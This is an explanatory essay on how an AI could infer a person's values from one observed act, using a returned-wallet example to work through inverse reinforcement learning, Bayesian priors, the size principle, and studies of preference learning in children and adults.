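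The ambiguity about thanks disappears once the AI sees Maya in a different city. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the AI watches her in, because every pair in the table predicts her behaviour perfectly in all of them. This ambiguity also exposes the AI to high regret. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

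Looking inside the person wouldn't necessarily show which values explain the act. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent whose entire program is known. It presses button A until someone outside flips a switch, then presses button B until someone flips the switch again. The program is compatible with three explanations. The agent may want to press A, in which case the switch interferes with it as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press B, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

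### What modest assumptions can do

One reply is that we can use what we already know about people to narrow the list. A reader of Armstrong's essay gave the example of picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. Under the reversed reward function he wanted to be stabbed, and under the zero reward he didn't care. He considered this enough to reject both, and thought more tests of the same kind would remove most of the harmful candidates. Another reader proposed two general requirements: the person's behaviour should serve their reward function much better than random behaviour would, and the planner should be quick to compute.

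Armstrong answered that it is easy to reject any particular reward function, but that a huge number of wrong ones remain, many simpler than the right one. Ruling them all out would take about as much information as writing down the right one. Another participant doubted that the assumptions were safe. People's actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people are good at getting what they want would then conclude that they want that future.

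The kitchen example assumes that people usually do what they want to do. A perfectly bad planner who wanted to stab himself would also have made the sandwich, so without that assumption the act doesn't count against that pair. Mindermann and Armstrong show that a learner needs some assumption of this kind, which they call a *normative assumption*, and that it can't come from observation alone. They don't show that the assumption is hard to find or that people would disagree about it. They point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

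In Maya's case, the assumption that people usually do what they want rules out the bottom row of the table and anything like it. This helps, because an AI that acted on minus P would do the opposite of what she wanted. But the assumption doesn't rule out P, N or G, because each describes a sensible person who got what she wanted. More specific assumptions, such as how often people act for thanks, could separate them, but these are also easier to get wrong. Trying to learn the behaviour model from data hasn't yet solved the problem. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning it in a separate step from the reward function and ran into significant practical problems.

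### Options and facts the learner left out

A learner can assume the right degree of rationality and still list the wrong values because it has misunderstood the person's situation. The simplest such mistake is about which options the person had. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner thinks a person could have done something that was impossible, it may conclude that the person strongly preferred not to do it. Suppose the shop desk was closed when Maya found the wallet. An AI that believes it was open would think she passed up an easy way to return the wallet and approached the owner herself instead. It would treat this as evidence for G, since leaving a wallet at a desk earns no thanks. If the AI knew the desk was closed, it could not infer from her choice whether she wanted thanks.

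Other mistakes concern what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed has to find another motive, such as wanting a walk, and might then recommend walks to someone who wanted coffee. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that watches someone repeatedly forget and reset their passwords might conclude that they enjoy resetting them. Maya may not have known how much money was in the wallet. If she thought it held only a bus ticket, returning it is weak evidence of what she would do with £200.

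The learner also has to decide what the act was before it can explain it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand. Software that labels the blow as an action like any other treats it as a sign of the pilot's values, without evidence that it is one.

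Long-term plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that understands the plan could get every day right, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the first learner. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right value. An AI that sees only one of the 100 days will almost certainly see a boring one. Maya's act could likewise have been a step in a longer plan, if she wanted a job at the shop and knew that the owner of the wallet worked there.

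Each entry on the AI's list therefore has to include what Maya believed and which options she had, as well as a value. "P, and the desk was closed" and "P, and she didn't trust the desk" both explain the act. But if the AI later finds a wallet near an open desk, it should use the desk under the first explanation and avoid it under the second.

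## Weighing the candidates by the choice made and the reason it was seen

Once the AI has a list of values that could explain Maya's act, it can work out how probable each of them is. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it gave each value before the act, and uses a behaviour model to find how probable the act was under each value. Bayes' rule combines these into a *posterior*, the probability of each value after the act:

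P(value | act) = P(act | value) × P(value) / Σ P(act | value′) × P(value′).

The sum covers every value on the list, so the posteriors add up to 1. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the values are reward functions and the act may be a long sequence of moves, but the calculation is the same.

### The returned wallet in numbers

Suppose the three values, property (P), need (N) and gratitude (G), score Maya's options like this:

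| Value | Give it back in person | Leave it at the desk | Keep it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under P, the desk is as good as giving the wallet back in person, because the woman gets her property either way. Under N, it is worse, because she needs the money now and may not think to ask at the desk. Under G, the desk is the worst option, because it earns no thanks, while keeping the wallet at least brings in £200.

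The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. With β = 1, a score of 2 counts for e² = 7.39, a score of 1 for 2.72 and a score of 0 for 1. The chance that Maya gives the wallet back in person is therefore 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.47 under P, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67 under N. It is also 0.67 under G, which has the same three scores in a different order. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

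| Value | Chance of the act | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| N | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| G | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Although Maya returned someone's property, the AI now rates it less likely that she cares about property. This is because under P the desk would have been an equally good choice, so P splits its probability between two actions, while N and G each give more probability to the one she took.

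The act is equally probable under N and G, so it can't separate them. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior, and seeing a hundred more wallets returned in the same circumstances would not change it. Leaving the wallet at the desk would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.24 under N and 0.09 under G, so it would have favoured N by nearly 3 to 1.

The act is weak evidence even between P and N, since it shifts the odds toward N by a factor of only 0.67 / 0.47, or about 1.4. Assuming that Maya is more careful doesn't help much. Even if she never made a mistake, the act would have a probability of one half under P and 1 under N, a factor of 2. At a factor of 1.4 per act, an AI that starts out thinking P eight times as probable as N would have to see six such acts before it considered N more probable. Its conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior, including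 any mistake the designer made in setting it.

An experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik may show the same effect in infants. An adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, though most of the infants preferred the crackers. She then held out her hand and asked for some. The 14-month-olds offered her broccoli in 12.5% of cases and the 18-month-olds in 69%, although both groups had seen the same thing. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) suggest that the difference comes from what the infants had learned beforehand. An infant who has seen few choices can reasonably assume that everyone has the same tastes, and one adult who likes broccoli isn't enough to overturn that. An infant with more experience can reasonably think that tastes differ, which makes the adult's own reaction the best evidence of what she wants.

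Their simulated learner made this shift as observations accumulated. But when it started undecided between the two assumptions, it passed through an early phase that the infants' results don't show. The simulation matched the infants better when the learner started with a 90% prior that everyone's tastes are the same.

### When the person had no alternative

Even an act that looks kind gives no evidence about a person's values if they had no alternative. Suppose the desk was closed and the woman had already taken hold of the wallet, so Maya could only let her have it. The act then has a probability of 1 under all three values, so the posterior equals the prior.

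If the desk was closed but nothing else had changed, Maya could still have kept the money. Giving the wallet back then has a probability of 0.88 under P and N and 0.73 under G. From equal priors, the posteriors are 0.35 for P, 0.35 for N and 0.29 for G, so the AI has learned very little. P is also no longer less probable than N, as it was before. The AI therefore has to know which options Maya rejected in order to weigh her choice.

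Children seem to understand this before they start school. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a box of toys. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and 18% red discs and 82% blue flowers for the rest. In every case, a squirrel puppet looked in and took out five red discs. The child then had to give Squirrel the toy he liked, choosing from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder that had not been in the box. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

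| Share of red discs in the box | Times children chose the disc, out of 2 | Chance that someone with no preference takes five discs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1 in 32 |
| 18% | 1.67 | about 1 in 5,300 |

The last column, which treats the five draws as independent, shows why the rare discs are stronger evidence. Someone who doesn't care which toy they get will almost never take five discs from a box that is mostly flowers, while someone who loves discs easily will. When the box holds only discs, both will take five every time.

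Squirrel made five choices, and the children would have learned far less from one. Someone who always picks discs is only 5.6 times as likely to take a disc from the 18% box as someone with no preference. For the half-and-half box the ratio is 2 to 1, which is also the most that Maya's act can favour N over P.

In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the AI's calculation would predict the children's answers. Their model, borrowed from economics, gives each feature of a toy a value and adds these up to score the toy. It uses the softmax rule for Squirrel's choices and Bayes' rule to infer the feature values, starting from a prior centred on zero. It then predicts which toy a child would offer. The predictions correlated at 0.93 with the children's choices, and changing the model's only adjustable number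 made little difference to the fit. That is impressive for such a simple model, although it only had to predict choices from three boxes of toys.

The model and the children differed most on the box that held only discs. In the model, taking discs from that box gives no evidence of what Squirrel likes, but the children still chose the disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2. Picking at random from three toys would give 0.67. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Squirrel could have left the box alone, in which case taking discs did show that he liked them. When they added one unseen option to each choice, the correlation rose to 0.95. They predict that the children's tendency would disappear if Squirrel clearly had to take something. A designer likewise has to decide whether to count walking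 past the wallet among Maya's options.

Even younger children respond to what a person passes over. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, toddlers who watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily concluded that she preferred that kind if it made up 18% of the box, but not if it made up 82%. Lucas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ma and Xu, in which 16-month-olds saw an adult choose a boring toy six times. The infants later offered her a boring toy 44% of the time if exciting toys had been available in greater numbers, but only 9% of the time if the boring toy had been the only option.

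A single choice is especially poor evidence of how *much* a person wants something. In a then-unpublished experiment by Hu and colleagues, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet never had to choose between A and B, but 86% of the children thought it preferred A. It had picked B more often in total, so the children were going by how consistently it chose each toy. Maya has returned one wallet out of one, which looks perfectly consistent, but that one return would look the same if she usually kept the wallets she found.

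The model in these studies assigns value to an option's features, so it can predict choices between things the person has never been offered. But like the copier with the dashboard light, it can assign value to the wrong feature. Lucas and colleagues warn that if a person chooses by a feature that children don't notice, children may infer that the person likes another feature that happens to go with it.

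People don't generalise a preference to everything. In experiments by Fawcett and Markson, two-year-olds met two adults, one of whom liked the same things as the child. Each adult then reacted to a new object that the child couldn't see. The children tended to choose the object favoured by the adult who shared their tastes if it was another toy, or something similar such as a book. When the new object was from a very different category, such as food when the shared taste was in television shows, their choices showed no clear pattern.

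Adults also make inferences of this kind. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) reports three experiments with a computer task in which people used evidence about others' preferences to decide whom to learn from. The researchers' model also uses the softmax rule, which they chose for its simplicity while acknowledging work on its shortcomings. A close match between such a model and human judgments shows that people reason roughly as if others chose this way, but not that others actually do.

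### Why the example reached the learner

The AI can also learn from the fact that it saw this case rather than another. Suppose it is now fairly sure that Maya cares about property but doesn't know how widely that concern applies. A narrow rule might cover 10 kinds of case, such as lost wallets, phones and keys. A broad rule might cover 100 kinds, including those 10 plus borrowed books, unpaid debts and refunds paid by mistake. Under both rules, the wallet should go back to its owner.

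Now suppose that, to teach the AI, Maya picked the example at random from the cases her rule covers. The chance of picking this kind of wallet is 1 in 10 if her rule is narrow and 1 in 100 if it is broad. If the two rules were equally probable beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 1 for the narrow one. A second example from the same 10 kinds makes them 100 to 1, because two random picks from the broad rule's 100 kinds would rarely both fall within those 10. The *size principle* is that each example drawn from the cases a rule covers favours narrower rules over broader ones, provided they fit the examples.

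The philosopher Joshua May illustrates this weighing with dice in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times without showing it. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one. After a single roll below 6, the ratio would be only about 1.7 to 1.

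If Maya came across the wallet by chance, none of this applies. She would have found it whether her rule was narrow or broad, and she would have returned it under either rule. The odds between the rules therefore stay even, no matter how many wallets she finds. Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when the examples are drawn from the rule itself, and *weak sampling* when, as here, they arise for unrelated reasons.

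Maya didn't choose to find a wallet, but she did choose what to do with it, which is why P could lose weight relative to N earlier. Under softmax choice, a value gets less weight when other *actions* would have satisfied it equally well, for much the same reason that a broad rule gets less weight under the size principle. But a value should get less weight for covering other *situations* only if Maya influenced which situation the AI saw.

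Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether people draw this distinction. They taught adults a small artificial language with four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in another, though most of the other verbs could appear in that second order. They then looked at whether learners thought the missing combination was wrong or had merely not come up.

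All participants saw the same sentences and found out which were grammatical. Some learned that an adult speaker of the language had produced the grammatical sentences, which suggests strong sampling. Others had to guess whether each sentence was grammatical and then got feedback, so they had no reason to think that anyone had drawn the sentences from the language. The first group overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most of the second group thought it was fine, because the groups had different beliefs about where the sentences came from.

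That experiment used many examples, and an AI with only one depends on such beliefs even more. In Maya's case, those beliefs alone determine whether the AI gets odds of 10 to 1 or no evidence about how far her rule extends.

### Learning moral rules from a single violation

Researchers have used the size principle to explain how people learn moral rules. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, distinguishes between thinking that people shouldn't do something and thinking that one must stop them from doing it. The first is an *act-based* rule, which forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen. A *consequence-based* rule forbids both. If Maya's rule is "don't keep other people's property", the AI only has to return the wallets it finds. If her rule is "don't let people lose their property", the AI should also step in when a stranger pockets a wallet, which Maya might not want.

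In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that the size principle can explain why people draw such distinctions. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their experiments. Participants saw examples in which someone broke a rule by causing an outcome. They then judged that other acts causing similar outcomes also broke the rule, but that failing to prevent such an outcome did not. They applied the rule to failures to prevent an outcome only if the examples had included some.

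The size principle applies because one kind of rule covers a subset of the cases the other covers. As May explains, the promises a person breaks are a subset of all broken promises. If parents correct a child only for breaking her own promises, the narrower rule becomes more probable, because under a rule about all broken promises we would expect some corrections to involve promises broken by other people.

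*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single violation was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. The size principle alone can't easily explain this, because if the consequence-based rule covers twice as many kinds of case, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. Participants probably also had a prior in favour of act-based rules.

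Ayars and Nichols propose that people acquire this prior from the rules they already know, most of which are act-based. They call it an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules of a certain type are usually like. In one study, participants learned three rules and then judged a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely than those who had learned act-based rules to think that the new rule also forbade letting the outcome happen. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In the last, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. An AI that infers a rule from one act will likewise depend on the rules it learned before.

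Rules can also apply only to some people. Nichols gives the example of the Mbuti, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir gave 480 adults and 120 children examples of people from one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule, then asked whether the rule applied only to that group. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, roughly as the size principle predicts. The five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence.

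Both adults and children chose the broad rule more often than a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would have. They may have expected rules to apply to everyone, or not fully believed that the examples came from the rule. Either way, an AI that applied the size principle strictly would generalise less than people do, and might disappoint someone who expected it to understand a lesson as a person would.

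*Learning social rules* accepts the size principle for arbitrary rules but objects to using it to explain moral rules, arguing that learning where a rule applies is different from understanding what it is for. Someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases that serve the same purpose, or notice that its limits make no sense. For example, a law might let men but not women own property, but it is hard to think of a purpose for property rights that applies only to men. A learner who had seen only men own property would infer the narrow rule by the size principle and never question it.

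May raises the related problem that the evidence in this account consists mostly of what parents and society treat as violations, which can be a poor guide to what is right. He also doubts that statistical learning explains some important changes in moral views. For example, many Americans came to accept gay people after someone they loved came out, because they noticed an inconsistency between how they felt about that person and what they believed in general, not because they had received a better sample of violations.

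These objections show that the calculation is limited, not that it is wrong. It identifies the rule that most probably produced the examples. This is close to what an AI needs to work out what Maya meant to teach. It is less useful for working out what she would endorse after thinking about it, because her example may come from a rule whose limits she has never considered.

As with P, N and G, the calculation can also select only from the rules on its list. Partington and colleagues give their model two rules, one that applies to the sampled group and one that applies to everybody.

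### Showing and doing

The size principle assumes that a teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule, but a good teacher picks examples that rule out wrong ideas. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of teaching someone what an even number is. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable random draws, but a learner who saw the first might well conclude that "even number" means "2".

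Ho and colleagues applied this to demonstrations. Their model of a teacher imagines an observer who uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from each possible act, and who assumes that the person is simply doing the task. The teacher prefers acts that would lead this observer to the right answer:

P(show act | R) = P(R | act)ᵅ / Σ P(R | act′)ᵅ.

The number α measures how carefully the teacher chooses. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at high values they almost always pick the act that best reveals R.

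To see whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues had 60 people move through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, which makes eight combinations. The participants practised with all eight, then played again knowing which colours were safe. One group just played for points, worth two cents each. The other group also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's winnings as well. The researchers excluded two people because of missing data.

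| Average behaviour | Doing the task | Showing the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Number of times a tile was revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People just doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it went out of their way to step on safe colours, and sometimes moved back and forth between them, which would make little sense for someone who only wanted to reach the goal. Both groups still won about the same number of points. The teaching model predicted the demonstrators' behaviour better than a model of ordinary planning did.

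A simpler experiment produced the same pattern with three possible goals on a grid. People who were showing the goal took a route that made their goal clear early in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

Ho and colleagues also gave people's routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task. It learned the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, which suggests that an AI can benefit from a lesson without recognising it as one. However, the researchers had restricted the algorithm so that no tile except the goal could be worth more than zero. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from someone stepping back and forth on purple tiles that those tiles were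 worth visiting for their own sake.

The experiments didn't test what happens when a learner mistakes an ordinary act for a lesson, but we can use the equations to work it out for the wallet case. Suppose the AI thinks Maya was teaching it and expected it to start with equal priors on P, N and G.

| How the AI interprets the returned wallet | P | N | G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An ordinary act | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
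| A lesson from a casual teacher (α = 1) | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| A lesson from a careful teacher (α = 5) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The AI becomes almost certain of N if it thinks Maya is a careful teacher. Someone carefully teaching P would have left the wallet at the desk, since thanks can't explain that. Someone carefully teaching G would have kept the money, because G explains that act better than the other values do. Maya did neither, so N is the only value that a careful teacher would plausibly have taught this way. But if she was just returning a wallet and thinking about property, the AI has read meaning into options she never considered, and it would confidently give the rich stranger's money away.

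The opposite mistake, taking a careful lesson for an ordinary act, is usually milder. Suppose Maya did want to teach P, and left the wallet at the desk although its owner was in sight. An AI that recognised the lesson would give P a posterior of 0.79. If it missed the lesson, it would give P 0.58, and so would still consider P more likely than not.

Either mistake can do harm when the AI is inferring how broadly a rule applies. If Maya holds the broad rule about property and the AI mistakes a wallet she happened to find for an example she picked at random from her rule, it will wrongly favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1 and may then fail to return a borrowed book. If she was teaching the narrow rule and the AI thinks it merely witnessed the act, it will consider both rules equally likely. It may then extend her lesson to 90 kinds of case, even though her choice of example was evidence against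 doing so.

An AI that isn't sure why it saw the act can include that doubt in its calculation. Let q be the probability that Maya picked the example at random from her rule as a lesson, and suppose that otherwise all 100 kinds of case were equally likely to come up. The example then has a probability of q/10 + (1 − q)/100 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one, so the odds for the narrow rule are 1 + 9q to 1. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the example was a lesson, it should favour the narrow rule by 5.5 to 1. Even at 10%, the odds are 1.9 to 1, which is stronger evidence than Maya's choice gave about whether she holds N or P.

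## Adding knowledge that one act does not contain

Maya's choice shifted the odds between property and need by a factor of only 1.4, so most of what the AI concludes about her has to come from what it knew beforehand. A designer can supply that knowledge by setting the priors manually. Researchers have also tried to get it from tasks the AI has already practised, how a person's values depend on one another, people's sense of which acts are alike, something the person says while acting, and a written explanation of the behaviour.

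### Practice on other tasks

A robot that has worked in many homes could learn that people usually want it to go from one landmark to another, avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from them. It would then need to learn much less about each new task. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) showed how a program could learn such expectations by first solving many IRL problems.

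Their reward function is a neural network whose adjustable weights start at θ. For each practice task, the program takes a few demonstrations and adjusts the weights to fit them:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

L measures how improbable the demonstrations are under the reward function, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The program then tests the adjusted weights θ′ on other demonstrations of the same task, and moves the starting point θ so that weights adjusted from it will do better next time. After many tasks, a small adjustment from θ is enough to produce a good reward function for a new task. Since a small adjustment can't move the weights far, the starting point works like a prior. For simple linear models, adjusting from θ in this way is equivalent to using a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, but for deep networks this is only a rough analogy.

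Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to find an object or carry it to another place. The agent practised on 1,004 tasks and then saw five demonstrations of each new task.

| Method | Success on new tasks in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying the demonstrations | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| IRL without practice | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| IRL after ordinary training on the practice tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |
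| IRL from the learned starting point | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Learned starting point, before any demonstration | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Ordinary training on the practice tasks hurt more than it helped. It produces weights that suit all the tasks on average, and learning a new task from those weights worked poorly. The learned starting point helped most when demonstrations were scarce. In a second experiment, with goals and obstacles on a map, IRL without practice did as well as IRL with practice once it had 20 or more demonstrations.

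The practice itself required demonstrations of every practice task, which is expensive if people have to provide them. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, avoided this cost by letting the program practise alone in a simulator that told it how much reward it had earned. Their system, BASIS, learns a set of features f₁, f₂, … that it can use to describe the reward in every practice task:

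R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

The features stay the same from task to task, and only the weights w change. The system also learns how much of each feature an action will lead to in future, so it can evaluate an action under new weights without relearning how the world works. When it observes a new person, it mainly has to find their weights.

For Maya, the features might be whether the owner gets her property, whether money reaches someone who needs it, and whether anyone thanks Maya. One act can't determine the weights of these three features, but choosing three weights is a far smaller problem than choosing among all the reward functions a neural network could represent.

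In a fruit-picking game, BASIS first trained on collecting one kind of fruit at a time, then learned from a demonstrator who wanted 80% red fruit and 20% orange. It outperformed the other methods with less than a third of the demonstrations, though the experiment used up to 10,000. In simulated motorway driving, it predicted the driver's reward more accurately than the other methods after a single demonstration. The driver preferred the left lane, and BASIS stayed there 80% of the time, compared with 60% for an imitation method that also did fairly well.

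Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to what the person will demonstrate. If none of the tasks rewarded getting money to people who needed it, "need" might not be among the features, and the system would then have no good way to represent N. The designer no longer has to list possible values, but still affects what the AI can infer by choosing the practice tasks. More recent robots often rely instead on language models, which have already learned much about human aims from text.

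### Predicting one value from another

No set of practice tasks can cover everything a person cares about, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI can still predict values like this, because people want many things for the sake of other things. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion there, because the cousin presumably values health, which a scorpion threatens. Statistics about other people can predict which songs someone will like, but they help little when a situation is highly personal or has never happened before.

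He expresses the idea as a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each xᵢ is something that o makes more or less likely. In the simplest version, the impact works out as

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)).

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose that having the flu is 100 points worse for her than not having it, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 points to her, but it would be worth nothing if she knew she was immune.

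The probabilities have to describe what causes what. People with the flu are more likely to have tissues by the bed, but that gives Miriam no reason to avoid tissues. De Font-Reaulx therefore says the full formula should use the probability of x if someone brought o about.

An ordinary reward function can record that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, but not that she wants it in order to avoid the flu. An AI that relied on such a function might keep booking vaccinations for her after she became immune. It also could not infer that she would like other protection against the flu.

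The same reasoning applies when the AI finds a wallet after its owner has gone. It could put up an unsigned notice, which it has never seen Maya do. Suppose the notice raises the owner's chance of getting the wallet back from 20% to 50%. If Maya holds P and scores the wallet's return at 2, the notice is worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to her. If she holds G, it is worth nothing to her, because nobody would know whom to thank.

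De Font-Reaulx supports his case with neuroscience research suggesting that people's brains carry out calculations of this kind, but he doesn't test a learner that uses the formula. His argument is also stronger for predicting what someone will value from their reasons than for inferring their reasons from an act. If the AI knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine, it can safely predict that she will value being vaccinated. If it only sees her get the vaccine, it has to guess the reason, and she may have done it because her employer insisted. The scorpion is an easy case because hardly anyone's basic values favour having one in the bedroom. But people's basic values do differ over the rich stranger's wallet, so the AI can use the formula to extend P or N to new cases but not to work out which of them Maya holds.

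The formula also leaves open what to do about values that rest on mistakes. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they believe it is nearly harmless.

### A human sense of similarity

An AI can also extend a value to new cases by judging how similar they are to the one it saw. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a robot that is told off for stealing sweets. The robot should conclude that it must not do other things its owner would regard as similar, without having to try each one first.

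With only one example, the AI's sense of similarity determines everything about how it generalises. In Gaussian process regression, a method that Wynn and colleagues analyse, the learner estimates the score of a new act from the scores of similar ones. After a single example, the estimate is just

estimated score = similarity to the observed act × score of the observed act,

if an act has a similarity of 1 to itself and the learner expects a score of zero when it has no evidence. Suppose Maya's return of the wallet scores 2. An AI that rates returning a borrowed book as 0.8 similar to it, and giving money to a poor passer-by as 0.3 similar, will score the book at 1.6 and the gift at 0.6. Another AI might pay more attention to the poor woman and the £200, and give the two acts the opposite ratings. It would then value the gift more, although it had seen exactly the same thing.

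Wynn and colleagues tested whether a more human sense of similarity helps. They wrote short descriptions of 50 acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each act was from 0 to 100 and how similar the acts were to each other. The researchers also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models and built a learner on each set. Each learner spent up to 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the acts and receiving a score based on people's ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

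Learners whose similarity ratings were closer to people's chose better acts, both during learning and afterwards, and chose fewer acts that people rated below 50. The researchers found much the same pattern for nine of ten values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an act is, where human-like similarity didn't significantly improve choices among unseen acts. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on each person's abilities.

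A mathematical analysis suggests that mistakes about how new acts resemble familiar ones do more damage than mistakes about how familiar acts resemble each other. In simulations, a learner whose similarity judgments were inaccurate enough did worse than one that ignored similarity.

Judging similarity as people do doesn't help with every task. An earlier paper by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), mentions image-classification models that performed better despite being less human-like. Wynn and colleagues also found that human similarity ratings were not the best guide in a task where an act's score was the number of characters in its description. Their main experiment averaged ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so an AI that uses those ratings will generalise from Maya's act as a typical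 rater would, even though Maya may not be typical.

### A sentence spoken with the demonstration

If Maya had said "It's hers" as she handed over the wallet, the AI would have known more about her reason. Suppose people who hold P say this 60% of the time in such a situation, and people who hold N or G say it 10% of the time. Starting from equal priors, the act alone gave P a probability of 0.26, and her words would raise it to 0.68. This assumes that Maya meant what she said and wasn't trying to look honest in front of the owner.

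*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language in a similar way with a robot arm that brings someone a mug of coffee. The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A demonstration that curves around the laptop might mean the robot should avoid the laptop or stay close to the person, or that the user just likes curved paths.

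The user adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A large language model reads it and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. The robot could simply delete the irrelevant ones, but if the language model made a mistake, it would lose information it needed. Instead, the researchers train the reward function to ignore them by minimising

L_IRL + λ L_mask.

The first term measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations. For the second, the program randomly changes each irrelevant number and measures how much the reward changes. λ sets how heavily that change counts. If the instruction was about the laptop, a reward function that responds to the table's position is therefore penalised, but it can still use that position if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

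Hwang and colleagues simulated users with different preferences about five things, including the mug's angle and its distance from the person's face. Their comparison method also received the same instructions as input, but without marks for what was relevant. The new method was up to 15% better at predicting which of two movements a user would prefer. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, and the comparison method needed up to 4.7 times as many to match it. Both methods had already learned from other users' preferences, so these figures don't measure what a robot could learn from one demonstration alone.

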